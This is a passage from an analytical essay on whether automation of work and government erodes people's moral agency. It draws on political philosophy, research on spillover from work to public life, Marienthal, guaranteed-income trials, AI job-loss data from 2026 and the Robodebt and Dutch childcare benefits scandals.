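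Nussbaum's account of hard choices also applies to Berber's dilemma. When two capabilities conflict, one option may be clearly better and still wrong someone. Poor parents in India, for example, have had to choose between sending their children to school and having enough to eat. Nussbaum thinks governments should try to remove such conflicts rather than just pick the lesser evil. The state of Kerala did so by introducing flexible school hours and a free midday meal worth more than the wages the children lost. Likewise, a hospital might be right to hand diagnosis to machines because they save lives, but still have a duty to look for a system that saves as many lives and leaves more decisions to doctors and patients.

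### How agency in one domain can sustain the rest

Exchange could also fail because a loss in one domain causes losses in others. Nussbaum adopts Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit's terms "fertile functioning", for an activity or condition that promotes others, and "corrosive disadvantage", for a lack that damages them. Her main example is Vasanti, a woman in Gujarat who had left an abusive husband. A loan from a women's organisation gave her secure work, which helped her to stay away from him, make friends and take part in politics. If she had lost that work, a new hobby would have had to make up for the loss of these benefits as well as the job.

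Alexis de Tocqueville thought that governing themselves in everyday life helped people do so in larger matters. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), he describes a mild, protective government that lets its citizens elect it but manages their daily affairs for them. He thought freedom in small matters might be even more necessary than freedom in great ones. He argued that people who obey in small things every day gradually give up using their own will, and that voting once every few years does not restore it. Eventually they become unlikely to choose good governors, because they have stopped governing themselves.

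John Stuart Mill argued that people who lose agency in public affairs are diminished in private life too. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he imagines a benevolent despot of superhuman ability who runs everything well. Mill expects the despot's subjects to stop thinking about public questions, since their conclusions would make no difference. He expects their sympathies to shrink too, because "the food of feeling is action", and someone who can do nothing for his country will stop caring about it. They would still have their private lives, but would devote them to comfort and amusement.

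If both are right, the average of someone's agency across domains is misleading, because high agency in one domain won't last long if agency in another is very low. But both rely on observation and argument rather than tests, and there is evidence against the bleakest reading. Members of the Polish trade union Solidarity had not forgotten how to act together after more than thirty years of communist rule. The union appeared in 1980 and had some ten million members within about a year.

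Still, Poles had kept other places in which to practise agency. The Catholic Church had remained largely independent of the state, and Solidarity began in a shipyard whose workers could stop production. Poland is good evidence that people can recover political agency after decades without it, if they still have agency elsewhere. It doesn't show whether Poles could have done so if automation had taken away the workers' power to stop production.

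### Separate spheres

Michael Walzer's *Spheres of Justice* (1983) offers a test that does not require adding up gains and losses across areas of life. Walzer argues that different goods, such as money, political office, education and love, belong to different spheres and should go to people for different reasons. He can accept considerable inequality within a sphere but objects to dominance, in which people who have one good can use it to get the others, as when the rich buy political office or better justice.

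Walzer was writing about inequality between citizens, but his test extends naturally to automation. If a man loses his job, the loss is tolerable as long as he still counts for as much as anyone else at the polling station, in court and in his congregation. If losing his job also makes him lose that equal standing, the loss is no longer tolerable. So one should ask whether a loss in one area leads to losses in others, and need not ask whether his new activities give him as much agency as the old ones.

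Someone who believes in compensation will try to create new outlets for agency, while Walzer would try to prevent people from converting one good into another, for instance by forbidding the sale of votes and limiting the influence of money in elections. Such rules would help the unemployed man even if he never took up anything new.

Kulveit and colleagues would reply that rules of this kind don't address the connection that worries them. The nurse who stops paying tax loses influence over the government without anyone buying it from her. Laws can more easily stop the rich from buying power than make a government depend on people whose work it doesn't need. So Walzer's test seems a good one, but extensive automation might make it very hard to pass.

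### What the rule for adding up changes

A simple model makes clear how much depends on exchange. Let *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ stand for a person's agency in work, public life and private life, each starting at 1. Her overall agency is:

*A* = ((*a*₁^*r* + *a*₂^*r* + *a*₃^*r*) / 3)^(1/*r*)

The number *r* determines how far a gain in one domain can make up for a loss in another. When *r* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, and agency is fully exchangeable. As *r* falls, low scores count for more. When *r* is close to 0, the formula gives the geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together. When *r* is a very large negative number, it gives almost exactly the lowest score, so gains in the other domains make no difference.

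Suppose a woman spends 40 hours a week at work and 40 on family, friends and other private activities, and that her agency in each area is proportional to the hours she spends on it. Her job then shrinks to 8 hours, and she gives the other 32 to private life. If her agency in each area started at 1, it falls to 0.2 at work, rises to 1.8 in private life and stays at 1 in public life.

| Rule | Her overall agency after the change | Private life needed to bring her back to 1 | Overall agency if all three domains fall to 0.5 |
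|---|---|---|---|
| Average (*r* = 1) | 1.00 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| *r* = 0.5 | 0.86 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Geometric mean (*r* near 0) | 0.71 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | No amount is enough | 0.5 |

By the average, she has lost nothing. By the geometric mean, she has lost more than a quarter of her agency. To recover it, she would need five times as much private life as before, or 200 hours a week, when a week has only 168. She could recover only if her private life also became more demanding or more important, as it might if she began caring for her father. By the minimum, she has lost four-fifths of her agency, and only work can restore it.

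If agency falls to 0.5 in all three domains, every rule gives the same answer, so the dispute over exchange matters only when losses are uneven. If Danaher is right that work, government and private life are all narrowing to a similar degree, his argument doesn't depend on that dispute. Opponents who accept that work will shrink a great deal, but hope that private life will make up for it, have to show that agency in one can be exchanged for agency in the other.

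The model oversimplifies. It gives the three domains equal weight, which Taylor would question, and it measures each domain against where the person started. If a man who used to attend one public meeting a year now attends two, his public life has doubled, and on the average this would make up for losing his whole job, even though he has clearly recovered little. Any serious measure would need a standard for how much agency in a domain is enough.

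### A measure in use

The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index has such a standard. The International Food Policy Research Institute, Oxford University's poverty research centre and the American aid agency USAID launched it in 2012 to track the position of women in farming households. Interviewers ask about five domains: decisions about production, control of resources such as land and credit, control over income, leadership in the community, and use of time. Each domain carries a fifth of the total weight. The domains contain ten indicators in all, and a woman's situation is rated adequate or inadequate on each. She counts as empowered if her adequate indicators carry at least 80% of the weight.

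This allows some exchange. Control over income is a domain with a single indicator, so a woman with no say in how her household spends its money can still reach exactly 80% and count as empowered if everything else is adequate. Nussbaum would presumably object. But having more than enough in one area doesn't raise a woman's score. A woman who leads three village groups scores no higher for leadership than one who belongs to a single group and can speak up in public, so her extra influence can't make up for having no land or credit.

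By this method, the woman in the model would score two out of three. Work, at 0.2, would fall short, while public and private life would pass, but the increase in private life to 1.8 would add nothing to her score. Whether she still counted as having enough agency would depend on the cut-off, which is a matter of judgement. A later version of the index, for evaluating development projects, uses twelve equally weighted indicators and requires a person to meet nine of them, or 75%.

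The index measures power over decisions, which a woman can have without using it responsibly. It is still useful here because it treats the domains as separate, and research on women's empowerment supports doing so. A review for the World Bank by Anju Malhotra, Sidney Schuler and Carol Boender (2002) concluded that women can have power in one area of life and not in others, so a project that helps them in one area won't necessarily help them elsewhere. In Sri Lanka, for example, Malhotra and Mark Mather (1997) found that paid work gave wives more say over household finances but not necessarily over other family decisions.

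These findings are evidence against the idea that agency in one domain automatically brings agency in the rest, and equally against the assumption that people who lack it in one domain will have more of it in another. But surveys like these mostly compare different women at one time. A farmer who has never controlled her income may differ in many ways from one who controlled it for twenty years and then lost it. Researchers can find out what such a loss does to the rest of people's lives only by following them through it.

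## What happens to the rest of life when people lose work or control over it

Sociologists have two rival predictions about how people's jobs affect the rest of their lives. According to the compensation hypothesis, people look outside work for whatever their jobs fail to give them, so a woman who follows a script all day will want to be in charge of something in the evening. The spillover hypothesis predicts that she will be passive in the evening too, because people carry their work habits into their free time.

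The dispute matters for people such as an insurer's claims handlers, who may keep their jobs while software decides nearly every case. If people compensate for losing control at work, the handlers should become more active in their families, clubs and politics, but if the effects of work spill over into the rest of life, they should become less active there too.

The sociologist Harold Wilensky described both possibilities in *Work, Careers, and Social Integration* (1960), using two imaginary car workers in Detroit with equally dull jobs. One goes home, collapses on the couch, belongs to no organisation and doesn't vote. The other rushes out of the factory gate, drives off at high speed and starts a fight in a bar. The second man is compensating for a day without freedom, but the fight isn't a gain in moral agency, so even if people do compensate for passive work, whether they recover moral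 agency depends on how they do it.

*Spillover Versus Compensation*, a review of research on work and life outside it, found support for each hypothesis under different conditions, but more for spillover overall.

The political theorist Carole Pateman applied the spillover idea to democracy in *Participation and Democratic Theory* (1970). Like Mill, she thought people learn to govern themselves by doing it in everyday life. She argued that people who have a say at work come to believe they can influence politics, and so take part in it more. *Political Spillovers of Workplace Democracy in Germany* (Jirjahn and Le, 2022) describes other ways this could happen. Workers who learn to speak at meetings can use that skill in a political campaign. They may also notice how much their working conditions depend on legislation, or start to care about workers elsewhere who have the same problems.

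### How much say people have at work

Robert Karasek, another sociologist, developed the spillover idea into a theory of jobs. He sorted jobs by how much control workers have over their tasks and skills, which he called decision latitude, and by how demanding the jobs are, for instance because of deadlines. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Demand/Control Model* (2011) gives doctors, nurses, engineers and managers as examples of people in active jobs, which are high in both. Passive jobs, such as those of billing clerks and janitors, are low in both. The theory predicts that people in active jobs learn from solving problems and become more active generally, while people in passive jobs gradually lose skills. The insurer's software would make its claims handlers' jobs more passive.

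Karasek tested this in *Job Socialization* (2004), using data from both 1968 and 1974 on 1,508 men from a random sample of Sweden's male workforce. Men in more active jobs became more active in politics and leisure over those six years, and differences in their own or their fathers' education did not explain the change. The compensation hypothesis predicts the opposite. The result also counts against the common-sense idea that a demanding job leaves people too tired for anything else.

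Temperament, like education, could create a misleading link between work and political activity. An energetic man may win promotion to an active job and join a political party without either causing the other. The sample also included no women.

Adman's *Unemployment, workplace democracy and political participation* found no such effect on politics in a later Swedish sample of 1,054 people, who were interviewed in 1997 and answered a postal survey in 1999. How much control people had over their own jobs made no substantial difference to their political participation. People who more often helped make decisions at meetings, gave presentations, or planned and chaired meetings were also more active in politics. But among people who had been equally active in politics in 1997, these activities made no significant difference to political participation in 1999.

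Most earlier research on how work affects political participation compared different people at a single time. Adman (2008), *Does workplace experience enhance political participation?*, argues that such research may have overestimated the effect of work, because politically active people tend to be active at work as well. For example, someone who volunteers to chair meetings at the office may have been organising her classmates at fifteen.

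Adman's own method could underestimate the effect. Suppose two women each went to two political meetings in 1997, and only one of them chaired meetings at work. If chairing makes people more political, she should be more politically active than the other woman by 1999, and Adman's method would detect the difference. But if she had been chairing meetings since 1985, her job might have made her more political long before the first interview, and the method would treat that gain as part of her starting point. Adman also warns that an effect may take longer than two years to appear, whereas Karasek's data covered six years.

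Mays (2019), in *Does workplace participation further the development of political interest and political participation?*, used a German survey that questions the same people every year to compare each person with themselves at other times. People's interest in politics rose as they gained autonomy at work, but greater managerial responsibility changed neither their interest nor their participation. Mays also found that much of people's political engagement could be traced to their social background and what they had learned earlier in life.

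The effect of autonomy appeared only when the survey asked people directly about their working conditions. This leaves some doubt, because a man who has grown more confident might report more control over a job that hasn't changed.

Jirjahn and Le used the same survey to study works councils, which are elected bodies that represent a firm's employees. German law gives these councils a strong say over matters such as working hours and devices that monitor staff. Workers at firms with a council were more likely to take an interest in politics, even if they did not sit on it, and this held when Jirjahn and Le compared the same people over time. Karasek and Mays studied people's control over their own tasks, whereas a works council gives employees influence over the firm, so this result suggests that influence in one institution may make people more interested in another.

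However, the link appeared only among men. Jirjahn and Le think women may have less time and energy for politics because they do more of the work at home. But Adman cites an American study in which taking part in decisions at work affected women's political participation and not men's. Because these results conflict, it is hard to say who would be affected most.

The Swedish and German results can be reconciled because Adman measured what people did, while the effects in Germany were on how interested they were, and someone can follow the news closely without acting on it. It is plausible that more control at work makes people somewhat more interested in public life, but that they need something else before they act. None of these studies found that people with passive jobs made up for them through politics. At best, Adman's findings suggest that work and politics are fairly separate, so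 a claims handler whose job becomes passive may remain as politically active as before.

### Eighty-seven studies, and no effect of longer hours

*The Political Consequences of Work* (Selenko, Schilbach and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 87 studies published between 1998 and 2023. People who had more autonomy, used more of their skills, earned more or got on well with their colleagues generally participated more in politics. That fits the spillover hypothesis, but only about a fifth of the studies followed people over time, so Adman's worry applies to most of them.

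People who feared losing their jobs were also more likely to protest, although the link with voting was less consistent. Selenko and colleagues conclude that people take part in politics when they have both the means and a reason. The timing of any response to automation therefore matters, because workers who expect machines to replace them may have a strong grievance while they still have their wages and colleagues. They also tend to trust political institutions less, so they may be angry but expect little from politics.

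The most surprising result is that several large surveys found no relationship between the hours people worked and how much they voted, protested or gave time to a cause, with a few exceptions, such as in Spain. If a lack of time kept people out of politics, those who worked thirty hours a week should do more than those who worked fifty. In interviews, however, people do say that long hours leave them no time for anything else.

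This weakens the hope that people will turn free hours into civic activity without further help. Free time may still be useful, because people who work short hours often have worse-paid jobs that use fewer of their skills, and these disadvantages could cancel out the benefit of the extra time. The surveys also included few people without jobs.

Workplaces may also widen political inequality. *Reinforcing the educational divide at work* (Geurkink, 2025) found that better-educated people get more opportunities at work to learn about politics, and that people with such opportunities participate more in politics. If spillover is real, many of the people who would gain most from an active job don't have one.

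### A village without work

A claims handler with a passive job still has wages and colleagues, and she may lose both if the insurer dismisses her. The best-known study of what happens after people lose their jobs comes from Marienthal, a small Austrian town where a textile mill employed most of the workers. The mill closed in stages between the summer of 1929 and February 1930. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel then studied how the townspeople lived without it.

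People in Marienthal read less after the mill closed, even though they had far more time. According to Fryer and Payne (1983), in *Book Borrowing and Unemployment*, loans from the workers' library fell by 49% between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging for them and had taken over another library's collection just before the closure. The number of books the average reader borrowed also fell by about half, from 3.23 to 1.60, which implies that about as many people used the library as before.

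Public life declined as well. *When Men Eat Dogs* (McMurry, 1933), a report for an American magazine, describes political organisations that lost between 30% and 60% of their members, although they had cut their fees to a minimum. Subscriptions to the Social Democrats' main newspaper, which ran long discussions of politics and economics, fell by 60%. A simpler paper from the same party lost only 27% of its readers, although it cost more than twice as much. Residents had once been proud of the town's park, but by the time of the study weeds were growing on the paths and nobody trimmed the hedges, even though many people had nothing to do.

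Looking after a shared park or taking part in a political party exercises moral agency much more than reading a novel does. Marienthal therefore counts against the view that people who lose one outlet for it will naturally turn to others.

Two exceptions were the cycling club, which grew because people could no longer afford train fares, and a Catholic kindergarten, which also grew. Women had less free time than men, since they still had children to look after and now had to cook and mend with almost nothing. McMurry thought this kept them more in touch with reality. But one woman of 39 said her best day would be the one when she could return to the mill, and not only for the money, because she could not bear to be so alone at home.

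The unemployed in Marienthal were too poor for the study to show what people do with free time when they have enough to eat. Unemployment relief was 10 to 20 American cents a day and lasted at most thirty weeks. After that, people could get a lower payment for up to a year, and then nothing. Anyone who took another job lost the payment. Some families ate cats and dogs, and only 15% of the children were in normal health. When the researchers sorted families by how they were coping, those who seemed unaffected had an average of 34 schillings a month, those who were resigned had 30, and those who had given up had 23. Despair could have reduced some families' incomes, but hunger is the more obvious explanation for much of the apathy.

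### Money, contacts and grievances

Unemployed people in modern Sweden are much better off than the people of Marienthal were, so Adman asked whether they still withdrew from politics. Studies of other countries, mostly the United States, had found that unemployed people were less active only because they tended to be poorer and less educated in the first place. In the 1997 survey, Adman found that unemployment made a difference even after he accounted for such differences in background. Unemployed people were less likely to vote, contact politicians or officials, or draw attention to an issue, for example by signing a petition. They were as active in political parties as people with jobs.

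He then tested three explanations: people can't take part, don't want to, or aren't invited. A lack of interest explained very little. Unemployed people had less money, were less active in organisations and had fewer contacts who might invite them to take part. They also had more to complain about, and dissatisfaction with their working lives made them slightly more active, but not nearly enough to make up for what they had lost.

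This finding is more hopeful than it sounds. If unemployed people mainly need money and someone to ask them to take part in politics, a tenants' association or a church could do some of what their workplaces used to do. It would be hard to know how to help if they had stopped caring about politics. The finding also fits poorly with the idea that agency, like a muscle, withers with disuse.

Other research supports the importance of contacts. Uppsala University's *Workplace Networks Open the Door to Political Appointments* (2025) describes a study of Swedish population data, which found that people are more likely to win a seat on a municipal council if a colleague is a politician. Schur's *Employment and the Creation of an Active Citizenry* (2003) found that having a job raised people's political activity in the United States by more than a third, mainly through higher income, civic skills,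 confidence that they could affect politics, and recruitment at work.

But Adman's results on unemployment are open to the objection he made to other people's work. He compared employed and unemployed people using a single survey, apart from a later measure of voting, and people who lose their jobs may differ from those who keep them in ways the survey missed. When he followed the same people over time to study meetings at work, an apparent effect disappeared. The effect of unemployment might also shrink if tested this way.

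### Where the lost hours went

The American recession of 2008 and 2009 provides better evidence about how people spend their time. Private-sector working hours fell by about 7% between 2008 and 2010, and the government was already collecting diaries in which thousands of people each year listed everything they had done the previous day.

*Time Use During Recessions* (Aguiar, Hurst and Karabarbounis, 2011) estimates that people spent about half of the working hours they lost in the recession on leisure. A simple comparison of the years before and after would suggest about 80%, but leisure had been increasing since long before the recession. The paper therefore compares American states. Where working hours fell more and leisure also rose more, it could attribute the extra leisure to the lost work rather than to the national trend.

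| What people did instead | Share of lost working hours | Out of ten lost hours |
|---|---|---|
| Leisure, including sleep | about 50% | 5 hours |
| Cooking, cleaning and other core housework | 13% | 78 minutes |
| Their own health care, education and civic activities | 12% | 72 minutes |
| Shopping | 8% | 48 minutes |
| Home maintenance and repairs | 7% | 42 minutes |
| Child care | 6% | 36 minutes |
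| Care of other adults | 4% | 24 minutes |
| Looking for work | under 1% | under 6 minutes |

Sleep took up more than two of the ten hours. Civic activities, doctors' appointments and evening classes together took up 72 minutes, so civic activities can't have taken much of the time. These figures are discouraging for anyone who hoped that people would put most of their lost working hours into public life.

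The findings on private life are more encouraging. People spent about one hour in ten looking after children or other adults, and much of the extra cooking and cleaning was presumably for their families too. A man who loses his job and spends the afternoon with his frail mother has taken on a responsibility, even if he spends more time watching television. Leisure also includes time with friends. So the recession produced some of the redirection that Danaher's critics expect, but much of the time went to activities that called for little moral agency.

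The diaries can't show whether the change would have lasted. Aguiar and colleagues point out that some people may just have taken courses or had medical treatment sooner than they otherwise would have. Most people also expected the recession to end.

### What people do with time they choose to take off

Unemployed people lose income as they gain time, so it is hard to tell how they would have used the time if their income had not fallen. A guaranteed income lets people work less without becoming poorer, but Danaher fears that it would also make them more like moral patients.

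The largest recent American trial ran from November 2020 to October 2023. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, studied 3,000 people in Texas and Illinois with low or moderate incomes, aged 21 to 40 when they joined. A randomly chosen third received $1,000 a month for three years with no conditions, and the rest received $50 a month. The larger payment raised the average household's income by about 40%. Participants recorded how they spent their days in a phone app, and the researchers also used surveys and official earnings records.

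People who received the larger payment worked one to two hours a week less than the others, and their partners cut their hours by about as much. The share of recipients in work fell by 4.1 percentage points. Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure, and some on travel other than commuting. The researchers could rule out even small increases in child care, exercise or self-improvement. Recipients did not spend noticeably more time with friends or with their children. The only change in whom they spent time with was a tentative decrease in time with their boss.

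Some recipients may have used their new freedom well without affecting these averages. The diaries showed that work fell by about 1.4 hours a week, or 12 minutes a day, and few people could take up a serious new responsibility in that time. The fall was also very uneven, with much of it coming from a minority who had no job at all. The trial is good evidence about what people do with slightly more free time, but weaker evidence about what they would do with forty extra hours a week.

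Not every trial finds that people work less. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) reports that the share of people in work rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points across 30 randomised American pilots with published results on employment. But many of these pilots paid much less or ended much sooner than the one in Texas and Illinois. One in Chelsea, Massachusetts, paid $400 a month for less than a year and had no significant effect on work.

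*The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, which reports on the same participants as Vivalt and colleagues, also found that the money had no effect on political participation or engagement. The trial could rule out an effect large enough to explain why richer Americans vote more than poorer ones. This casts some doubt on Adman's view that unemployed people withdraw from politics partly because they have less money. Contacts may matter more than money. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* describes a recipient who, to her own surprise, started going to political events because of a politically active friend she had met while volunteering at a health clinic.

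### Is leisure a loss of agency?

Vivalt and colleagues' results sound disappointing only if people should have done something more productive. The economist Damon Jones, quoted in Reason, replies that free time is good and that recipients used some of the money to buy it. Many of them would have struggled to buy it otherwise.

OpenResearch, which ran the trial, also reads the results favourably, writing in its *Unconditional Cash Study* (2024) that cash "creates the possibility for increased agency". Recipients spent more on basic needs and gave more financial help to other people. They could be choosier about jobs, and some moved to a different neighbourhood or became interested in starting a business.

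Several of these changes had limited results. Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in the quality of recipients' jobs and no clear increase in new businesses. But OpenResearch is right in its main point, that people had more choices. A woman who can afford to turn down a bad job has an option she lacked before, whether or not she finds a better job.

The financial help matters most by Danaher's standard, which is how much agency people exercise. Someone who sends part of each payment to a sister in trouble has understood another person's need and acted on it. This is some evidence against Danaher's idea that people living on a basic income mainly receive benefits.

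The leisure is harder to judge, because a diary could record both an hour of television and an hour spent listening to a friend whose marriage is ending as leisure. One recipient told OpenResearch that she now cared less about national politics and more about her conversations with her children and people in her community. This would count as withdrawal in a survey of political participation, although she may have been exercising more moral agency than when she worried about the news.

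Still, people probably didn't use their unmeasured leisure mainly to look after one another, since the diaries would have shown more child care or more time with friends. Rest is worth having, especially for people with tiring jobs, but mostly because of how it makes them feel. Counting all of this leisure as agency would make the objection to Danaher true by definition, since any way of spending an hour would make up for any other.

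### Being out of work when most people have jobs

These studies all took place in societies where most adults expected to work, which affects what unemployment does to people. Poverty is the most obvious complication. In *Technology, Work and Leisure*, Wilensky (1967) observed that the men who had gained the most free time often wanted more work. He thought the "leisure stricken" and the "poverty stricken" were becoming the same people.

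Lack of money can spoil free time, even for people who have plenty of time. Gautham, Hetschko and Howley (2024) examined how happy Americans felt during particular activities, and found that people in poorer families had more leisure but enjoyed it less. They enjoyed it less mainly for reasons other than what they did or who they were with, and worry about money seemed a better explanation. If automation made a society rich and the society shared the proceeds, people might use their time with more energy than the unemployed do now. In the guaranteed income trial, however, recipients felt better only in the first year, so a moderate payment does not seem to remove worry about money for long.

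Unemployment also carries shame, which Adman suggests may keep people from joining protests where they would have to identify themselves as unemployed. There would be less shame if hardly anyone had a job. Marienthal gives a small reason for doubt, because nearly everyone in the town was out of work and people still withdrew. But they were also hungry, and they had grown up in a country where skilled workers took pride in their trade. Children who had never expected to have a job might feel differently.

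The effect on social contacts is even harder to predict. Someone who loses her job today finds that her friends are at work on a Tuesday morning. If they were out of work too, they could all rehearse a play or repair the village hall together, and volunteers would be easier to find. But workplaces also draw some people into politics. If workplaces disappeared, other organisations would have to recruit these people, and nobody knows whether they would.

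The guaranteed income trial comes closest to separating the effects of free time from those of poverty, but most recipients kept their jobs, and they knew that the money would stop after three years. A 30-year-old who left her career to run a youth club would therefore have been taking a serious risk. People with a secure income for life might make bolder choices, or they might gradually lose the habit of making choices.

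Another difference could make a fully automated society worse than these studies suggest. The people of Marienthal had plenty of useful things to do for one another, but lacked food, money and hope. Machines that provided all the food could also do useful jobs such as trimming the hedges, leaving fewer tasks to draw people back into public life.

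## How far automation has reached into work and government

Danaher's first two trends are a massive fall in the number of human workers and a government that leaves its officials little to decide. American employment figures are a good test of the first trend, and so far they don't show it. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. But that loss is not statistically significant, since the threshold for a monthly change is about 122,000 (U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026, *The Employment Situation*).

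The unemployment rate fell because people left the labour force, which shrank by 178,000 in November and by a million over the year. Someone who gives up looking for work no longer counts as unemployed, so AI could be pushing people out of work without raising the rate. The October figures show little sign of this. The share of people aged 16 and over with a job was 59.3% and had barely changed since January. About 448,000 people wanted a job but had stopped looking because they believed none was available to them, slightly more than in August.

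People with jobs are not gaining free time. The average working week in the private sector was 34.4 hours in October, slightly longer than a year earlier. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a finding by the workplace analytics company ActivTrak that employees who use AI work 90 minutes more a day than those who don't. AI may not be the reason, since people with too much to do may be the keenest to try it.

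### Jobs lost to AI

Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is about one layoff for every 790 people who had a job in October.

The count could be too low, because it includes only cuts that a company announced and blamed on AI. If an insurer stops replacing claims handlers who retire, the count leaves out those lost jobs. Goldman's own model, which is meant to include such effects, put the net loss in June at about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries that AI affects.

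The figure could also be too high, since a company may rather blame AI than admit that sales are falling. Andy Challenger, whose firm tracks layoff announcements, points out that companies may be moving the money for a role into AI even if no machine takes over the work. If an employer dismisses a designer to pay for computing, she has lost her job because of AI even though her work has not been automated.

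The monthly number of announced job cuts blamed on AI varies widely. Challenger's firm recorded 38,579 in May 2026, about 40% of all cuts announced that month, and only 1,265 in October. If machines were steadily replacing workers, the numbers would probably vary less. The swings seem more likely to come from announcements by a few large companies.

Goldman also estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend. These jobs end when the buildings are finished, and few would suit copywriters who have been laid off.

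The losses are concentrated in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. In August, Goldman described the effects as limited to a narrow set of industries and workers, but Wilkins reports that by late October it also saw them in finance, telecoms and administrative services. Young technology workers now have a higher unemployment rate than technology workers as a whole. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that, among people who have lost jobs, those aged 35 and over have been hit hardest, and that finding work takes about five weeks longer.

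Danaher set no date for his prediction, so low unemployment in 2026 doesn't refute it. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Goldman's economists expect close to full employment through 2027 and a larger displacement of workers in the years after that. So far, almost no one who has a job has lost work as an outlet for agency because of AI.

### Decisions lost within jobs that remain

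Employment statistics don't show when software takes over a claims handler's decisions but she keeps her job and salary. Surveys of AI use come closer to measuring this. According to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 16% of American employees used AI every day in August 2026, 32% at least a few times a week, and 53% at least a few times a year. Daily use was 44% in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services, but between 8% and 17% in the other seven industries. In May, only 14% of employees in organisations that had adopted AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there.

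Most use of AI at work leaves the decisions with people. In the second quarter of 2026, Gallup found that 51% of those who used AI at work used it for writing and editing, 49% for searching or research, and 16% to automate tasks. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in mental effort. If software were making their decisions, we might expect them to find the work less demanding. But such self-reports are unreliable. The drivers in the Macquarie simulator thought they were more alert when the car drove itself, yet they reacted later.

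AI has gone further in programming than in any other occupation, though programmers have given up most of the typing and far fewer of the decisions. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and later 75%, and that human developers review all of it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reports Google's statement in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

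It is uncertain how many fewer software changes engineers now steer, because typing a single sentence of instructions may count as steering a change, just as spending a week on its design does. Engineers can also stop making the moral choices in their work without anyone deciding to hand those choices over. For example, an app can share its users' location by default or ask them first. An engineer who writes the code herself has to choose, but if a program writes it and she reviews 2,000 lines that work, she may never notice that there was a choice.

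In other jobs, software directs the worker, as in the warehouses Danaher describes. *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports an OECD survey of more than 6,000 managers in six countries about programs that instruct, monitor or evaluate staff. About 90% of the American firms surveyed used at least one such program, as did 79% of firms in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. More than a quarter of managers said they could not easily follow the programs' logic.

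These percentages overstate the change because they include ordinary software for planning shifts and recording hours. Much of the change also predates today's AI. Britain's Skills and Employment Survey found that employees' say over their own tasks was already falling in the 1990s. That supports Danaher's view that people can lose agency at work without losing their jobs, but it means AI is only the latest of several causes, after targets, scripts and closer supervision.

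### What governments have automated

No government publishes a full count of the decisions that machines make or influence, so the best substitutes are lists of systems. The US government's inventory for 2024 listed more than 1,700 uses of AI, over twice as many as the year before, and agencies classed 227 of them as able to affect people's rights or safety. In the same year, the Netherlands Court of Audit found 433 AI systems at 70 central government organisations. The organisations had entered only about 5% of these systems in the public register of algorithms.

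Such lists are a poor measure of how much officials still decide, because one entry may be a system that sorts a million tax returns and another a system that transcribes meetings for a single office. They also omit programs too simple to be called AI, even though these can do enormous damage.

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the clearest example. From 2015 to 2019 the government looked for overpaid benefits by taking people's yearly income from tax records and spreading it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a man earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost his job and lawfully claimed benefits. The program would treat him as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which he had earned nothing, and send him a bill. Officials had previously checked such cases with employers, but the scheme removed most of those checks and left the recipient to prove the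 bill wrong. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people in this way.

In many Robodebt cases, no official looked at the file. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is closer to what Danaher had in mind, which was officials approving automated decisions without examining them.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes how in 2013 the authority began using a program that learned from past cases and gave each application a risk score. The score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An official reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but was not told why a score was high.

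The official could only search the file for something wrong. Many files had a problem, such as a missing signature or a small contribution the parents had not paid. The authority then applied an all-or-nothing rule. Parents who had received €10,000 and could not prove they had paid €100 of their own share might have to return the whole €10,000. The authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, and many fell deep into debt. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

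The scores determined whom officials examined, and officials had no way to question the scores. To that extent the scandal supports the rubber-stamp claim. But the all-or-nothing rule came from officials' own reading of the law, which the country's highest administrative court upheld until 2019. The program directed this rule at foreigners and the poor, but a family that an official had picked at random would have faced the same demand. The scandal shows people applying a cruel rule without using their own judgement, which officials did long before they had computers.

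One official did use her judgement. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote a memo concluding that it had wronged a group of parents and ought to compensate them. In Danaher's terms she exercised her agency fully, because she understood the moral reasons and acted on them. But her superiors set the memo aside, and she had no influence over what the authority did. Parents, their lawyers, journalists and two members of parliament eventually exposed the matter, so a political remedy was still available, although it took years to work.

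### Do officials follow the machine?

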